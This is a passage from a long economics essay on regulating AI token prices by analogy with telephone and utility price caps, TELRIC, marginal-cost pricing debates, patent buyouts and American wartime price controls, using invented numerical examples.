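Rate-of-return regulation gives a company little reason to cut its costs, because lower costs eventually mean lower prices. Under a price cap, prices follow a formula whatever happens to the company's own costs. The usual formula is:

allowed change in price = inflation − X

The X factor is the percentage by which prices must fall each year relative to inflation. If inflation is 3% and the X factor is 5%, the company must cut its prices by an average of 2%.

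Suppose there is no inflation, and the invented AI company starts at $1.30 per million tokens with an X of 5%. The next year's cap is $1.235. If the company has cut its costs by 20%, to $1.04, it keeps 19.5 cents on every million tokens, or $1.95 billion a year. If its costs haven't changed, it loses 6.5 cents on every million. Either way, the cap stands until the next review, and regulators tend to hold one every four or five years, according to *Price Regulation and Incentives* (Sappington, 2000), a survey of telephone regulation.

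### A stopgap for British Telecom

The formula dates from 1983, when the British government was preparing to sell its telephone monopoly, British Telecom (BT). Officials wanted to limit BT's rate of return, while the prime minister's economic adviser preferred a levy on its profits. The government asked Stephen Littlechild, an economist at the University of Birmingham, to assess both proposals. He rejected them in *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983) and proposed a cap on the prices of local calls and line rentals, tied to the retail price index, Britain's measure of inflation. This method became known as RPI − X.

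Littlechild meant the cap to protect customers until competitors arrived. He recalls in *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (2024) that he expected the government and BT to agree on X within weeks, but it took about 15 months. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5%, and perhaps as much as 7.5%, while BT wanted 1% at most. A higher X meant cheaper calls but a lower price for the BT shares the government was selling. They settled on 3%.

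In February 1983, the MP Tim Eggar raised the problem of falling costs almost at once, asking in Parliament whether the formula assumed that equipment would not become much cheaper (Hansard, 1983).

### How a regulator chooses X

In a competitive industry, prices rise about as fast as the prices of inputs, such as labour and materials, minus the growth in productivity. X should therefore measure how much better the regulated industry can do than the rest of the economy on both counts:

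X = (industry's productivity growth − economy's) + (economy's input price growth − industry's)

In Sappington's example, productivity grows by 4% a year in the industry and 3% in the economy. Input prices rise by 0.5% in the industry and 1.5% elsewhere. Each gap adds one percentage point to X, so X is 2%. Regulators sometimes add a "stretch factor" to X for the extra savings they expect the cap to encourage.

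Most of these figures come from past years, and the choice of years can be contentious. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service in the United States, capped the fees that local telephone companies charge long-distance companies for connecting calls. The cap's X rose from 3.3% in 1990 to 6.5% in 1997. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the FCC's reasoning in *United States Telephone Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (1999).

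The FCC's own yearly estimates of X were −0.5% in 1986, 8.8% in 1990, 3.4% in 1992 and 6.8% in 1995. Depending on the starting year, they averaged between 5.2% and 6.1%. The FCC chose 6.0% and added a stretch factor of 0.5%. It gave the lowest averages less weight partly because the 1986 figure looked improbable, but it offered no evidence that the figure was wrong. It also cited an upward trend after 1992, which the court thought might be part of a cycle. It gave weight to AT&T's higher estimates, although it had already rejected the parts of AT&T's method that differed from its own. The stretch factor was also doubtful, because the data since 1990 presumably already included the savings that caps encouraged.

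The court told the FCC to explain the 6.5% figure better but did not find it too high. The figure stayed in force until June 2000, according to the law firm WilmerHale. The dispute covered a range of about one percentage point, but each tenth of a point was worth $23 million.

### Why companies hold back savings

A company that expects the next review to take away its savings has a reason to delay them. Suppose the invented company can spend $2.5 billion on new software that saves $1 billion a year, and the regulator resets the price to match costs every four years. If the company buys the software at the start of the first year, it keeps $4 billion of savings and gains $1.5 billion. If it thinks of the idea two years later, it would keep only $2 billion before the review and lose money, so it does better to wait until the review is over. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each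 saving lowers the next cap. The company can also move spending into the year that the regulator will study. Sappington describes a remedy for this, basing the new cap on costs over the whole period.

The ratchet gets worse if a regulator doesn't wait for the review. Britain's telephone regulator raised BT's X from 4.5% to 6.25% in 1991, although it had promised not to change it before 1992. Littlechild faced similar pressure after he became the electricity regulator. The government had given twelve regional distribution companies caps that let their prices rise by up to 2.5 points more than inflation. In 1991 one of them reported profits 31% above forecast, and newspapers and members of parliament soon demanded an early review. Littlechild refused, because breaking the agreement would have undermined the method he had invented. He proposed large price cuts at the scheduled review, but critics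 called them too small, and he reopened and tightened his proposals.

The FCC had the same worry in 1997. It recalculated the companies' caps as if the new X had applied a year earlier, but went back no further, to protect their incentives to become more efficient. The court agreed, saying that caps work only if companies believe "their efficiencies will not come back to haunt them."

### When only the company knows its costs

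Regulators also set caps without knowing how far a company could cut its costs. Suppose the AI company will be able to serve a million tokens next year for either 50 cents or 90 cents. It knows which, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely. If the regulator asks, the company has an incentive to answer 90 cents either way. A cap of 90 cents keeps the service running, but gives the company a profit of 40 cents per million tokens if its cost is 50 cents. A cap of 50 cents may bankrupt the company if its cost is 90 cents.

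The regulator can do better by letting the company choose between a cap of 70 cents, under which it keeps whatever it earns, and repayment of its audited costs with no profit. If its costs are 50 cents, it takes the cap and earns 20 cents. If they are 90 cents, it would lose 20 cents under the cap, so it takes the repayment. The regulator learns the company's costs from its choice, and customers pay an average of 80 cents instead of 90.

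The regulator can't lower the 70-cent cap to 50, because keeping costs low takes effort. Without some profit, a company that could reach 50 cents might choose repayment and let its costs drift up. In 1982, David Baron and Roger Myerson worked out the best policy for a regulator who cannot observe costs. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later studied a case closer to this example, in which the regulator can audit costs but cannot see how hard the company tried to reduce them.

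Sappington calculates how much customers can gain when a company may choose between a price cap and rate-of-return regulation. In his example, the regulator knows only that the company could raise its productivity growth by between 1 and 5 points. If the cap is compulsory, the best X is about 2.1%, because a higher one is too likely to ruin the company. If the company may stay under rate-of-return regulation instead, the regulator can set X at 2.5%, and customers can expect to be about 11% better off.

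The FCC offered a menu of this kind in 1995. Local companies could accept an X of 5.3% and keep all their profits, or choose 4.7% or 4.0% and return part of any high profits to customers. A company that chose 4.0% began giving back half of its extra profits once its return passed 12.25%.

A menu of options for AI would be harder to run. The repayment option depends on audited costs, and an AI company may buy most of its compute from a cloud provider that is also its investor.

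### What caps did for telephone customers

American states regulate local telephone service and moved away from rate-of-return regulation at different times, so economists can compare them. *The Impact of State Incentive Regulation on the U.S. Telecommunications Industry* (Ai and Sappington, 2002) compares rate-of-return regulation with price caps, profit sharing and moratoria on rate cases from 1986 to 1999. Companies modernised their networks more under all three alternatives than under rate-of-return regulation, but total investment, profits and household rates did not differ systematically. Costs were generally lower under moratoria, but under caps and profit sharing they were lower only where local competition was strong enough. Some business customers paid less under caps.

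The results of earlier studies that Sappington reviews are also mixed. One estimated that companies under price caps installed twice as much fibre-optic cable between 1986 and 1991 as companies under rate-of-return regulation, but that the difference almost vanished if the capped companies also had to share profits. Another found that basic local rates were about 10% lower under caps. Studies of operating costs found that caps raised them slightly or had no effect.

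States may also have relaxed regulation where competition was already growing, so competition could explain some of the benefits. In Britain, BT's peak-time long-distance prices fell by more than 60% after inflation between 1984 and 1993, but new competitors probably account for much of that drop.

The telephone evidence suggests that price caps are a modest improvement on rate-of-return regulation, with the clearest gain in new equipment. We can learn little from it about an industry whose costs might halve in a year.

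### A cap on AI prices

If Ramp's token index kept falling at its 2026 pace of 41% in about six months, it would drop by about 65% in a year.

Suppose a fixed amount of AI work costs $10 to supply and sells for $10, with no inflation. The first two rows of the table show what happens if the regulator lowers the cap by the FCC's 6.5% a year while costs fall by 65% a year. The last two show the opposite mistake, in which the regulator expects costs to fall by 65% a year but they fall by only 20%.

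| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, X of 6.5% | $10 | $9.35 | $8.74 |
| Cost, falling about 65% a year | $10 | $3.48 | $1.21 |
| Cap, X of about 65% | $10 | $3.48 | $1.21 |
| Cost, falling 20% a year | $10 | $8.00 | $6.40 |

With the low X, a company without competitors could after two years charge seven times its costs. Competitors, if it had any, would push the price far below the cap, so the cap would have no effect. With the high X, the company after one year loses $4.52 on every sale. It would ration its service, make it worse or close. American regulators can't simply let that happen, because the Constitution forbids confiscatory prices. The FCC therefore let telephone companies charge more when their returns fell below a set level, which ties prices to costs again.

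The 41% would be a poor guide to X because it measures prices, not costs. If sellers already charge less than it costs to provide AI, as Phillips argues, a regulator who set X at 65% in September 2026 would probably have made the second mistake.

X also depends on what the regulator holds constant. The research group Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on various tests fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Work that cost $10 would cost $1.11 a year later at the slowest of those rates and about one cent at the fastest. But the price of the newest models may not fall at all. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance had fallen very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models.

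New models would also let a company get around a cap on its average price. Regulators usually weight each price by the previous year's sales. Suppose a company sold 900 units of an old model and 100 of a new one last year, all at $1, and the cap holds the average at $1. The company then cuts the old model to 80 cents and raises the new one to $2.80. Last year's purchases would still cost $1,000, so the cap allows the change. But if customers now buy 100 units of the old model and 900 of the new one, they pay $2,600. A model released this year had no sales last year, so its price has no weight in the average.

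### Resetting the cap more often

Frequent resets would keep the price closer to costs. If costs fall by 65% a year and the regulator resets the cap annually, the price is nearly three times the cost by the end of the year. With quarterly resets, it is about 30% above cost by the end of each quarter. But costs would fall by 58% during a ten-month rate case, so quarterly resets would have to be close to automatic.

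More frequent resets would also strengthen the ratchet. Suppose a project costs $600 million and saves $100 million a month. The company can recover that cost with annual resets, which let it keep up to $1.2 billion of the savings, but not with quarterly resets, which let it keep at most $300 million.

Sappington recommends short periods between reviews when future costs are very uncertain, and long ones when the company has a lot of room to cut costs. AI probably has both features, so his advice supports both choices. He also favours shorter periods when buyers respond strongly to price, because a price above cost then reduces their use more. Phillips reports that businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September 2026 while their usage rose, which suggests a strong response, though usage was growing anyway.

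Profit sharing could limit the damage between resets. In a typical telephone plan, the company keeps all profit up to a 14% return, half of the profit between 14% and 16%, and nothing above that. On the invented company's $20 billion of capital, the band from 14% to 16% covers only $400 million of profit. Cutting its running costs by 10% would save $600 million, more than the whole band. Above 16%, the company would have no reason to cut costs further. A wider band would preserve the incentive but leave the company with larger profits.

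### Tying the cap to a market price

Some caps adjust automatically for a cost that the company can't control. When the British government sold British Gas in 1986, the company spent nearly half its costs on gas, so the formula became RPI − X + Y, where Y was the change in the cost of gas. Gas became much cheaper over the following years, and customers got the benefit straight away, according to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*

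The rental price of chips could serve the same purpose in an AI cap, but chip rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. In the earlier example, the rent for a GPU rose by half while better software doubled its output, so the cost of a million tokens fell from 50 cents to 37.5 cents. A cap that followed the rent would have risen to 75 cents. The regulator would need to adjust for output per chip, which the company knows much better than the regulator does. The company may also have some control over rents if its cloud provider is its partner.

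A cap could follow the price of tokens instead. But if a cap on OpenAI and Anthropic followed Ramp's index, it would follow the two companies' own prices, so it would rise by 10% if they both raised their prices by 10%. Under Silicon Data's broader index, an expensive model's cap could drop just because customers had switched to cheaper models.

The best market price for a cap to follow might be that of an open-weight model, which many competing companies can run. That would suit ordinary work that open models do well, but it would be little use for setting the price of a model that can do things no open model can.

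### Comparing companies with one another

Andrei Shleifer proposed a more complete answer to the ratchet in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). The regulator sets each company's price at the average cost of the others. If three companies can supply a million tokens for 60, 50 and 40 cents, their prices are 45, 50 and 55 cents. The first company loses 15 cents on every million tokens. If it cuts its costs to 45 cents, its price doesn't change, so it keeps the whole saving, but the other two companies' prices fall. No company can raise its own price by wasting money, and the regulator can update prices often without taking away any company's reward for cutting costs.

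Yardstick regulation is fair only if the companies are alike. Littlechild suggested a single X for England and Wales's ten regional water authorities, so that each would in effect compete with the others. The government decided that their costs and investment needs differed too much, and let their prices rise by 3 to 7 points a year above inflation, depending on the company, for the first five years. Littlechild later accepted that he had underestimated the problem. Sappington also cites differences between companies as the reason yardstick regulation is uncommon in telecommunications.

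There also have to be enough companies to compare. England and Wales had 23 water companies in 2002, according to the National Audit Office (2002), Britain's public spending watchdog. With 23 companies, one that inflates its costs by $1 raises each of the others' prices by less than 5 cents. With two, it raises its rival's price by the full dollar, so each can profit from the other's waste. OpenAI and Anthropic might recognize this without making a deal.

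The AI companies aren't very alike either. Roytburg reports that in early September 2026 OpenAI's customers paid an average of 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic's paid 90 cents. Ramp's economist thinks Anthropic probably has some power to charge more, but its models may also cost more to run. A yardstick would treat the whole difference in costs as inefficiency, even if some of it paid for better answers.

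The companies that run open-weight models for customers would be a better comparison group. Several of them can offer the same model on similar chips, so differences in their costs would mostly reflect how well they run it. But they don't have to pay to train the model, so a price based on their costs would not cover any of the developer's training costs.

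## How could a price pay for research when each extra use is cheap?

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion training a model that costs 50 cents to run for each million tokens. Over the model's life, the developer sells 5 quadrillion tokens, or 5 billion batches of a million. Training adds $1 to the cost of each batch, so a price of $1.50 covers both training and running the model, while a price of 50 cents recovers none of the $5 billion.

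A regulator may still be tempted to set a price near 50 cents. Once the model is trained, the developer will keep selling at any price above its running costs, because the $5 billion already spent is a sunk cost that shutting down would not recover. A price of 55 cents would please today's customers and keep the service running, but it would discourage investment in the next model.

### Charge the running cost and tax for the rest

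The American economist Harold Hotelling proposed in 1938 that governments set the prices of services such as railways, waterworks and power plants at marginal cost and pay the fixed costs out of taxes. To apply this to AI tokens, suppose customers would buy none at $3.50 a batch, and each dollar off the price adds 2.5 billion batches to sales. At $1.50 they buy 5 billion, and at 50 cents they buy 7.5 billion. The extra 2.5 billion batches are worth $1 each to their buyers on average and cost 50 cents each to supply, so the lower price creates a gain of $1.25 billion.

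To pay for it, the government has to raise $5 billion, and most taxes discourage work or investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy 25 cents this way, the whole gain disappears. The British economist Ronald Coase made this objection in his 1946 article "The Marginal Cost Controversy", which gave the dispute its name. Hotelling had suggested lump-sum taxes, according to a guide to Coase's work by Essential Scholars (2023). People owe a lump-sum tax whatever they earn, so it discourages very little, but few governments rely on one.

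In *Patent Buyouts* (1998), Kremer points out that a high price on a new product is a kind of tax. In the example, customers pay $1 towards training on top of 50 cents of running costs, which is like a 200% tax on tokens alone. A government that needed $5 billion would be unlikely to raise it that way. In *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property* (2004), Duffy replies that mark-ups on inventions usually do less harm than taxes, partly because most inventions have competitors. By this reasoning, the case for a subsidy is stronger for an AI model that nothing else can match than for one with close rivals.

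Coase also doubted that a government could tell which projects deserved the money. If it pays the fixed costs of a commuter railway, people move further out because the fare is cheap, and their journeys then seem to justify the railway. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a firm can pay a clerk $1.20 for a job or buy a million tokens to do it. At 50 cents it buys the tokens, and the government counts the firm as a customer when deciding whether to pay for the next model, even though the firm would not have paid the full $1.50.

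Subsidies also attract lobbying. The customers who already buy 5 billion batches at $1.50 would save $5 billion if the price fell to 50 cents, four times the gain to the economy, so they would press for the subsidy whether or not it was worth having. Taxpayers who use little AI would pay for those who use a lot.

Coase's side largely won the debate, which Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, date to 1938 to 1950. Duffy reports that regulators now generally let a natural monopoly charge more than its marginal cost.

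A subsidy on use may not reach the customer if the price is not controlled. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a theoretical market in which a developer sells access to its model to a firm that adapts it for users. A small subsidy can benefit everyone, but under other conditions the developer raises its fee by more than the subsidy, so the firm pays more than before and adapts the model less.

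### Buy the model and give it away

A government can also buy an invention after it exists. In 1839 France bought the rights to the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, in exchange for pensions of 6,000 francs a year for Louis Daguerre and 4,000 for his partner. It then let anyone use the process, except in England. Within months, translators had put Daguerre's manual into a dozen languages, and other inventors soon improved the chemistry and the lenses.

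The difficulty is deciding how much to pay for a patent. Kremer would have companies bid for it at auction. The government would then offer the inventor the patent's private value, as estimated from the bids, multiplied by a fixed mark-up. He suggests a mark-up of at least two, because inventors collect only part of the benefit they create. One study he cites examined 17 innovations and found an average return of 56% to society and 25% to the inventor. The government would let anyone use most of the inventions it bought, but it would sell a few of the patents, chosen at random, to the highest bidder so that bidders had a reason to work out what each patent was worth.

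In the example, a seller free to set any price would do best at $2, where it would sell 3.75 billion batches and earn $5.625 billion above its running costs. Companies should therefore bid about that much. Doubling that amount gives $11.25 billion, which equals what customers would gain from the model at 50 cents a batch. The two figures match because the example uses a simple demand pattern. In a real market, doubling the bid could give a figure far from what customers would gain.

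Kremer sees collusion as perhaps the main weakness of his patent buyout plan, since an inventor could bribe others to bid high in the auction that sets the price. He would base the government's offer on the third-highest bid to make this harder. Governments can also cheat. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000, then stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid and had Whitney arrested. The legislature reversed the decision in 1804.

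Buying AI models would raise further problems. A free model would take customers from its rivals, as the free daguerreotype process may have done to a competing English one. Kremer's remedy is to auction close substitutes together, but Duffy points out that improvements usually arrive one after another. AI developers release new models every few months. Kremer thought drugs were the best candidates for his scheme because they need little development after approval, but developers keep correcting AI models after release. A government also could not take back a model's published weights if someone found a dangerous use for them.

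Prizes that officials award at their discretion have a worse record. In 1991 the FCC began giving valuable radio licences as rewards to companies that developed new wireless services. Duffy describes the heavy lobbying that followed, and Congress ended the programme in 1997.

### Charge for access separately

Coase thought Hotelling should have compared marginal-cost pricing with a two-part price, in which each customer pays a fixed fee for access and then marginal cost for use. If the developer has 10 million customers, each could pay $500 once and then 50 cents per million tokens. The fees would cover the $5 billion, and customers who had paid the fee would have no reason to forgo a use worth more than 50 cents per million tokens.

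But the fee drives away light users. If 2 million customers decide the model isn't worth $500, the other 8 million must pay $625 each, and some of them may leave too. The developer could let light users skip the fee and pay $1.50 per million tokens instead. Someone who needs only 100 batches would then pay $150 instead of $550, but would contribute only $100 towards training, so the fee for everyone else would have to rise.

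An access fee also works only if customers can't share. A telephone line is hard to resell to thousands of strangers, but a software company can easily pay one fee and pass on cheap tokens to its own customers. A developer could charge by the number of users or set a larger fee for larger buyers. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a larger fee leaves room for fewer competitors among firms that sell AI-based products.

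### Charge some customers more than others

Ramsey–Boiteux pricing takes its name from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey and the French economist Marcel Boiteux. It puts the largest mark-ups on the customers who respond least to price:

(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = k ÷ price sensitivity

Price sensitivity is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The regulator uses the same k for every group and sets it just high enough to cover the fixed cost.

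Suppose that at $1.50 businesses buy 4 billion batches and students buy 1 billion, and that a 1% price rise reduces businesses' purchases by 0.5% and students' by 2%. The formula gives a price of about $1.64 for businesses and 61 cents for students. At those prices, businesses buy slightly less, students buy six times as much, and the developer still recovers its $5 billion. The mark-up is about 70% of the businesses' price and 17% of the students' price.

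Setting prices by each group's sensitivity to price reduces total use less than a single price does, but it charges the most to customers with the fewest alternatives. A hospital that has built its records system around one model would pay more than a company that could easily switch. The regulator also needs to know how sensitive each group is, which the developer is likely to know better. A developer could exaggerate how dependent some customers are on its model, to charge them more and undercut its rivals elsewhere.

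### Charge what an ideal new network would cost

In 1996 Congress required America's local telephone monopolies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors. The FCC rejected Ramsey pricing for these leases and chose a method called total element long-run incremental cost, or TELRIC. The regulator estimates what each part of the network would cost if the company built it now with the most efficient technology available, keeping its switching centres where they were. It then adds a share of the company's common costs. The price does not depend on what the company actually spent.

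This protects customers from paying for waste. But like a rate base valued at reproduction cost, it can keep a company from recovering sensible past investment when technology gets cheaper. *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) gives the example of a telephone switch, which cost a local company about $200 per line in the late 1980s but $70 or less by 1997. TELRIC rates were based on the lower price.

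For AI the gap could open much faster. Suppose the developer sells its 5 billion batches evenly over two years and starts at $1.50 a batch. By the second year, others can train an equally good model for $1 billion. That lowers the ideal cost to 70 cents a batch, and the regulator cuts the price to match. The developer recovers $2.5 billion in the first year but only $0.5 billion in the second, which leaves $2 billion unrecovered. To break even, it would have needed a first-year price of $2.30.

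The local telephone companies challenged TELRIC and lost in the US Supreme Court's *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002). The Court held that "cost" need not mean past spending, since a merchant asked what his goods cost may quote today's wholesale price. The method also let state commissions allow faster depreciation and a higher return on risky equipment. In the AI example, faster depreciation would permit the $2.30. The companies had not shown that any particular rate was confiscatory, so a company could still challenge a price that clearly was.

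Hausman, who had testified for the telephone companies, argued that faster depreciation was not enough. A competitor that leases can leave if demand is lower than expected, while the owner is left with the equipment. He calculated that the investment part of the price should be 3.2 to 3.4 times higher to compensate the owner for this risk. He predicted that without this mark-up, competitors would lease instead of building. But competitors reported investing $55 billion in new facilities from 1996 to 2000, and the local companies did not dispute the figure. This is only weak evidence for TELRIC, because the industry was booming and the courts were still deciding whether the rules were lawful.

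### Should the price include failed models and safety work?

Suppose a developer trains two models for $5 billion each, and one is too poor to sell. The developer must then recover $10 billion from the other, which requires a price of $2.50 a batch. A price of $1.50 would cover only the successful model's costs and leave the developer $5 billion short. Hausman raised this problem with TELRIC, citing services such as Picturephone, an early video telephone that failed. A drug company would face the same shortfall if it had to sell its successful drugs at cost.

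If the regulator counts the cost of every failed run, the developer has little reason to avoid failures and could label unrelated research as a failed attempt. The regulator could instead exclude failures and let each successful model earn a premium. If half of all runs fail, each success would recover twice its cost. At $5 billion a run, a developer that made three attempts would spend $15 billion, and would collect $20 billion if two succeeded or $10 billion if only one did. This rewards good judgment, but the regulator has to estimate how often runs fail, and developers keep most of that information private. American law would probably allow either approach, since the Supreme Court let Pennsylvania make utilities bear the cost of their cancelled nuclear plants.

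Safety work raises a different problem, because skipping it saves money immediately. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour might cost $500 million, or 10 cents per batch. Under a price cap, a developer that skips the tests keeps the 10 cents. TELRIC could be worse, because a regulator might leave the cost out of the price on the grounds that the most efficient supplier wouldn't run the tests. If the law required them, even the most efficient supplier would have to pay for them, so their cost would belong in the price.

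The regulator could repay audited spending on voluntary safety work separately, so that cutting this spending would not raise profits. That would require a definition of safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer but also easier to sell, and a developer would gain by classifying all of that training as safety work.

### What regulation did to new products

Customers usually lose more by missing out on a product than by paying too much for it. In the example, they gain $5 billion from buying the model at $1.50. A price 10 cents too high would reduce that gain by about half a billion dollars, while a ceiling so low that nobody trains the model would eliminate it.

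Hausman measured losses of this kind for two telephone services. In 1981, AT&T asked the FCC to let it offer voice mail through its local network. The FCC refused to let it combine voice mail with local service, and a court settlement then barred the local companies from offering voice mail until 1988. They introduced it in 1990, five to seven years late by Hausman's estimate. Using prices and subscriptions in 18 states, he estimated that voice mail was worth $1.27 billion a year to customers, with a range of about $0.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

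Mobile phones reached Americans seven to ten years late because the FCC could not decide which companies should have the licences. Hausman valued the service at $31 billion to $50 billion a year. If Americans had had it in 1983, at a price 50% higher than in 1994 and with half the demand, the gain that year would still have been about $17 billion.

The economist Ariel Pakes, commenting on Hausman's paper, accepted the rough size of the lower estimates but doubted the method, which requires guessing how many people would buy a product at prices no seller has charged. Pakes also noted that Hausman had not counted possible benefits of delay, such as preventing one company from dominating the new market.

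We can learn little about price limits from this evidence, because bans and licensing caused both delays. States did not regulate the price of voice mail. *Telecommunications Regulation and New Services*, a study of Indiana, is more relevant. When the state moved away from rate-of-return regulation, the local telephone company created new services at three times the earlier rate, and expected delays in approval nearly disappeared. The study predicts that the company would have introduced 12 times as many services if the new rules had applied throughout. But it covers only one company in one state, and the number of services doesn't measure how much customers valued them.

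### What access rules did to investment

European countries also made former telephone monopolies lease their lines to competitors at regulated prices. Grajek and Röller (2012), in *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, followed more than 70 operators in 20 countries over ten years. They scored each country by how many of five kinds of access rule it had. They estimate that the rules reduced the total stock of infrastructure by about €16.4 billion, or almost 23%. The former monopolies invested less. Competitors invested more in total because there were more of them, but each one invested less.

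Grajek and Röller also found that regulators granted competitors easier access where the former monopolies had built more. A regulator would face the same temptation after a developer had trained a model. Companies that expect such treatment will build less.

The estimate depends on the study's method, because regulation and investment influence each other. Grajek and Röller used neighbouring countries' rules and governments' political positions to isolate the effect of regulation. A simpler comparison showed no significant effect. Grajek and Röller did not measure prices or customers' overall welfare, so the rules could have been worthwhile despite the lost investment. Deutsche Telekom, a former monopoly that had to lease out its own network, helped fund the research.

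The dispute continues over fibre-optic networks. In 2025 Spain's regulator ended most of the access rules for the fibre network of Telefónica, the former monopoly. By then Telefónica had only the second-largest share of broadband customers, at 32%, according to Advanced Television's *CNMC removes restrictions on Telefónica's FTTH network* (2025). It must still give competitors access to its physical infrastructure. The heads of Vodafone, iliad and other competitors have warned that European Commission plans to relax access rules would bring back monopolies and stifle investment, according to Computer Weekly's *EU broadband challengers warn of fixed connectivity monopolies*. Each side says the other's preferred rules would reduce investment, and each would profit from the rules it prefers.

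AI has no comparable record yet. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) uses a theoretical model in which one developer supplies an AI model to two firms, which pay to adapt it with their own data. Stronger price competition between the firms can hurt their customers, because lower prices give the firms less reason to spend on adapting the AI model. Such competition helps customers only when computing or data preparation is expensive. Computing subsidies help only when those costs are low, so falling computing costs would strengthen the case for subsidies and weaken the case for measures that push prices down.

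## What happened when governments fixed prices across a whole economy?

Utility regulators set prices for a single industry, but price-setting would be hard to confine that way if AI made most goods. The closest precedents are general price controls, which the United States adopted four times in the twentieth century: in both world wars, in the Korean War and under President Nixon.

The table shows how much consumer prices had risen over the previous twelve months at four points in each programme. The figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *One hundred years of price change*.

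| Programme | When controls began | A year later | When controls ended | Highest in the next two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War (August 1917 to November 1918) | 18.9% | 17.9% | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| Second World War (May 1942 to June 1946) | 13.0% | 7.8% | 3.1% | 20.1% |
| Korean War (January 1951 to early 1953) | 7.9% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Nixon (August 1971 to April 1974) | 4.4% | 2.9% | 10.1% | 12.2% |

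Inflation ended up low under the controls of the Second World War and the Korean War. It rose sharply after decontrol in 1946 but hardly changed after decontrol in 1953. The design of the controls explains part of this, but taxes, the money supply and harvests were also changing.

### The First World War

Congress never passed a general price law during the First World War. The National Defense Act of 1916 let the president order Army supplies "at prices named by him" and seize the plant of any owner who refused, according to Pencavel's *American Workers' Experience with Socialism During the World Wars* (2025). From August 1917, the Food Administration and the Fuel Administration had power over many retail prices, while other agencies fixed the prices of particular goods with little coordination. Sellers soon found ways around the limits. For example, shoppers who wanted wheat flour at the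 official price often had to buy rye or potato flour with it, according to economic historian Hugh Rockoff's overview of price controls for Econlib.

The controls hardly slowed inflation. The money supply roughly doubled between 1914 and 1919 while output grew by about a quarter, so there was about 60% more money per unit of output. The government let the controls lapse after the armistice. Prices kept rising at 17.3% a year until June 1920, then fell by more than 20% in just over two years. The officials who managed prices in the next war badly wanted to avoid another boom and bust.

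### The Second World War: from selected prices to a freeze

In the year to December 1941, American producer prices rose by 17% and consumer prices by 10%, as Higgs (2009) reports in *The Two-Price System*. President Roosevelt created a price office by executive order in April 1941. The Emergency Price Control Act of January 1942 gave its successor, the Office of Price Administration (OPA), a basis in law.

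Phenomenal World's *Pragmatic Prices* (2022), an excerpt from a book by the economist Isabella Weber, describes what the OPA did next. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith ran its price controls. His staff set price ceilings one commodity at a time, and by the autumn of 1941 these limited about 40% of wholesale prices. Sellers mostly obeyed them even before the government could impose penalties. But there were far more products than the staff could price, and wages and farm prices remained largely free. Consumer prices rose 11.9% between April 1941 and April 1942.

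The financier Bernard Baruch, who had led the War Industries Board in the First World War, urged the government to freeze every price at its current level. Economists at the Office of Price Administration opposed him at first and then gave way. Their General Maximum Price Regulation of 28 April 1942 set each seller's ceiling at the highest price that seller had charged for the same item in March.

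A price freeze spares officials from working out what each good should cost, but it can shrink a seller's margin if his supplier has already raised prices. Suppose a grocer sold coffee in March for 25 cents a pound, from stock that had cost him 20 cents in January, and the wholesaler had since raised his price to 24 cents. If the government freezes both prices at their March levels, the grocer's margin on his next order falls from 5 cents to 1. The government can let him charge more, or it can pay the wholesaler 4 cents a pound to lower his price to 20. With the subsidy, customers still pay 25 cents and taxpayers pay the other 4. At the end of 1943, the newspaper review *Interest Focused on Economic Stabilization* noted that the government had come to rely on such subsidies to bring some prices down.

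The freeze slowed inflation but didn't stop it, partly because farm prices and wages were still rising. In October 1942 Congress told the president to stabilise prices, wages and salaries at their levels of 15 September, as far as practicable. Workers and farmers disliked this, the Democrats lost heavily in that autumn's elections, and Leon Henderson, the head of the OPA, resigned.

In April 1943 Roosevelt issued what he called a hold-the-line order (*Executive Order 9328*, American Presidency Project). Officials had to cap all prices that affected the cost of living and could allow only the increases that the law required. They could still raise some prices and lower others, as long as the total cost of living did not go up. The government could forbid employers to hire people at higher pay than in their last job, unless the move helped the war effort. Roosevelt also asked the state commissions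 that set utility rates to refuse increases.

In a memo to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, *Effects of "Hold the Line" Executive Order*, Krost and Williams (1943) called the chances of freezing wages as rigidly as the order required "extremely small". But twelve-month inflation fell from 8.1% in April 1943 to zero in May 1944, and it stayed at or below 3.2% until July 1946. Rockoff thinks the order's simplicity helped. The public could easily understand a freeze, whereas each change the OPA had made to individual prices on its economists' advice had brought lobbying and complaints of unfairness.

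Price ceilings were only part of the policy. Roosevelt said in the order's preamble that neither ceilings nor rationing could stop inflation alone, and that Americans would have to pay more tax, spend less and save more. Personal saving rose from about 6% of national output before the war to more than 20% in 1942–44, according to Phenomenal World. Without that saving, people would have tried to spend far more on the goods in the shops. Output also nearly doubled between 1940 and 1944, because the economy had entered the war with idle workers and factories.

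### Coupons and black markets

Rationing shares out scarce goods and also makes cheating harder. Suppose the council in the town with many bakers prints coupons for the 700 loaves the bakers make each day under the $2 ceiling, and a baker must hand in a coupon for every loaf's worth of flour he buys. If he illegally sells 100 loaves at $4 without coupons, he can't replace the flour. Customers are also less tempted to pay $4, since each can count on a share at $2.

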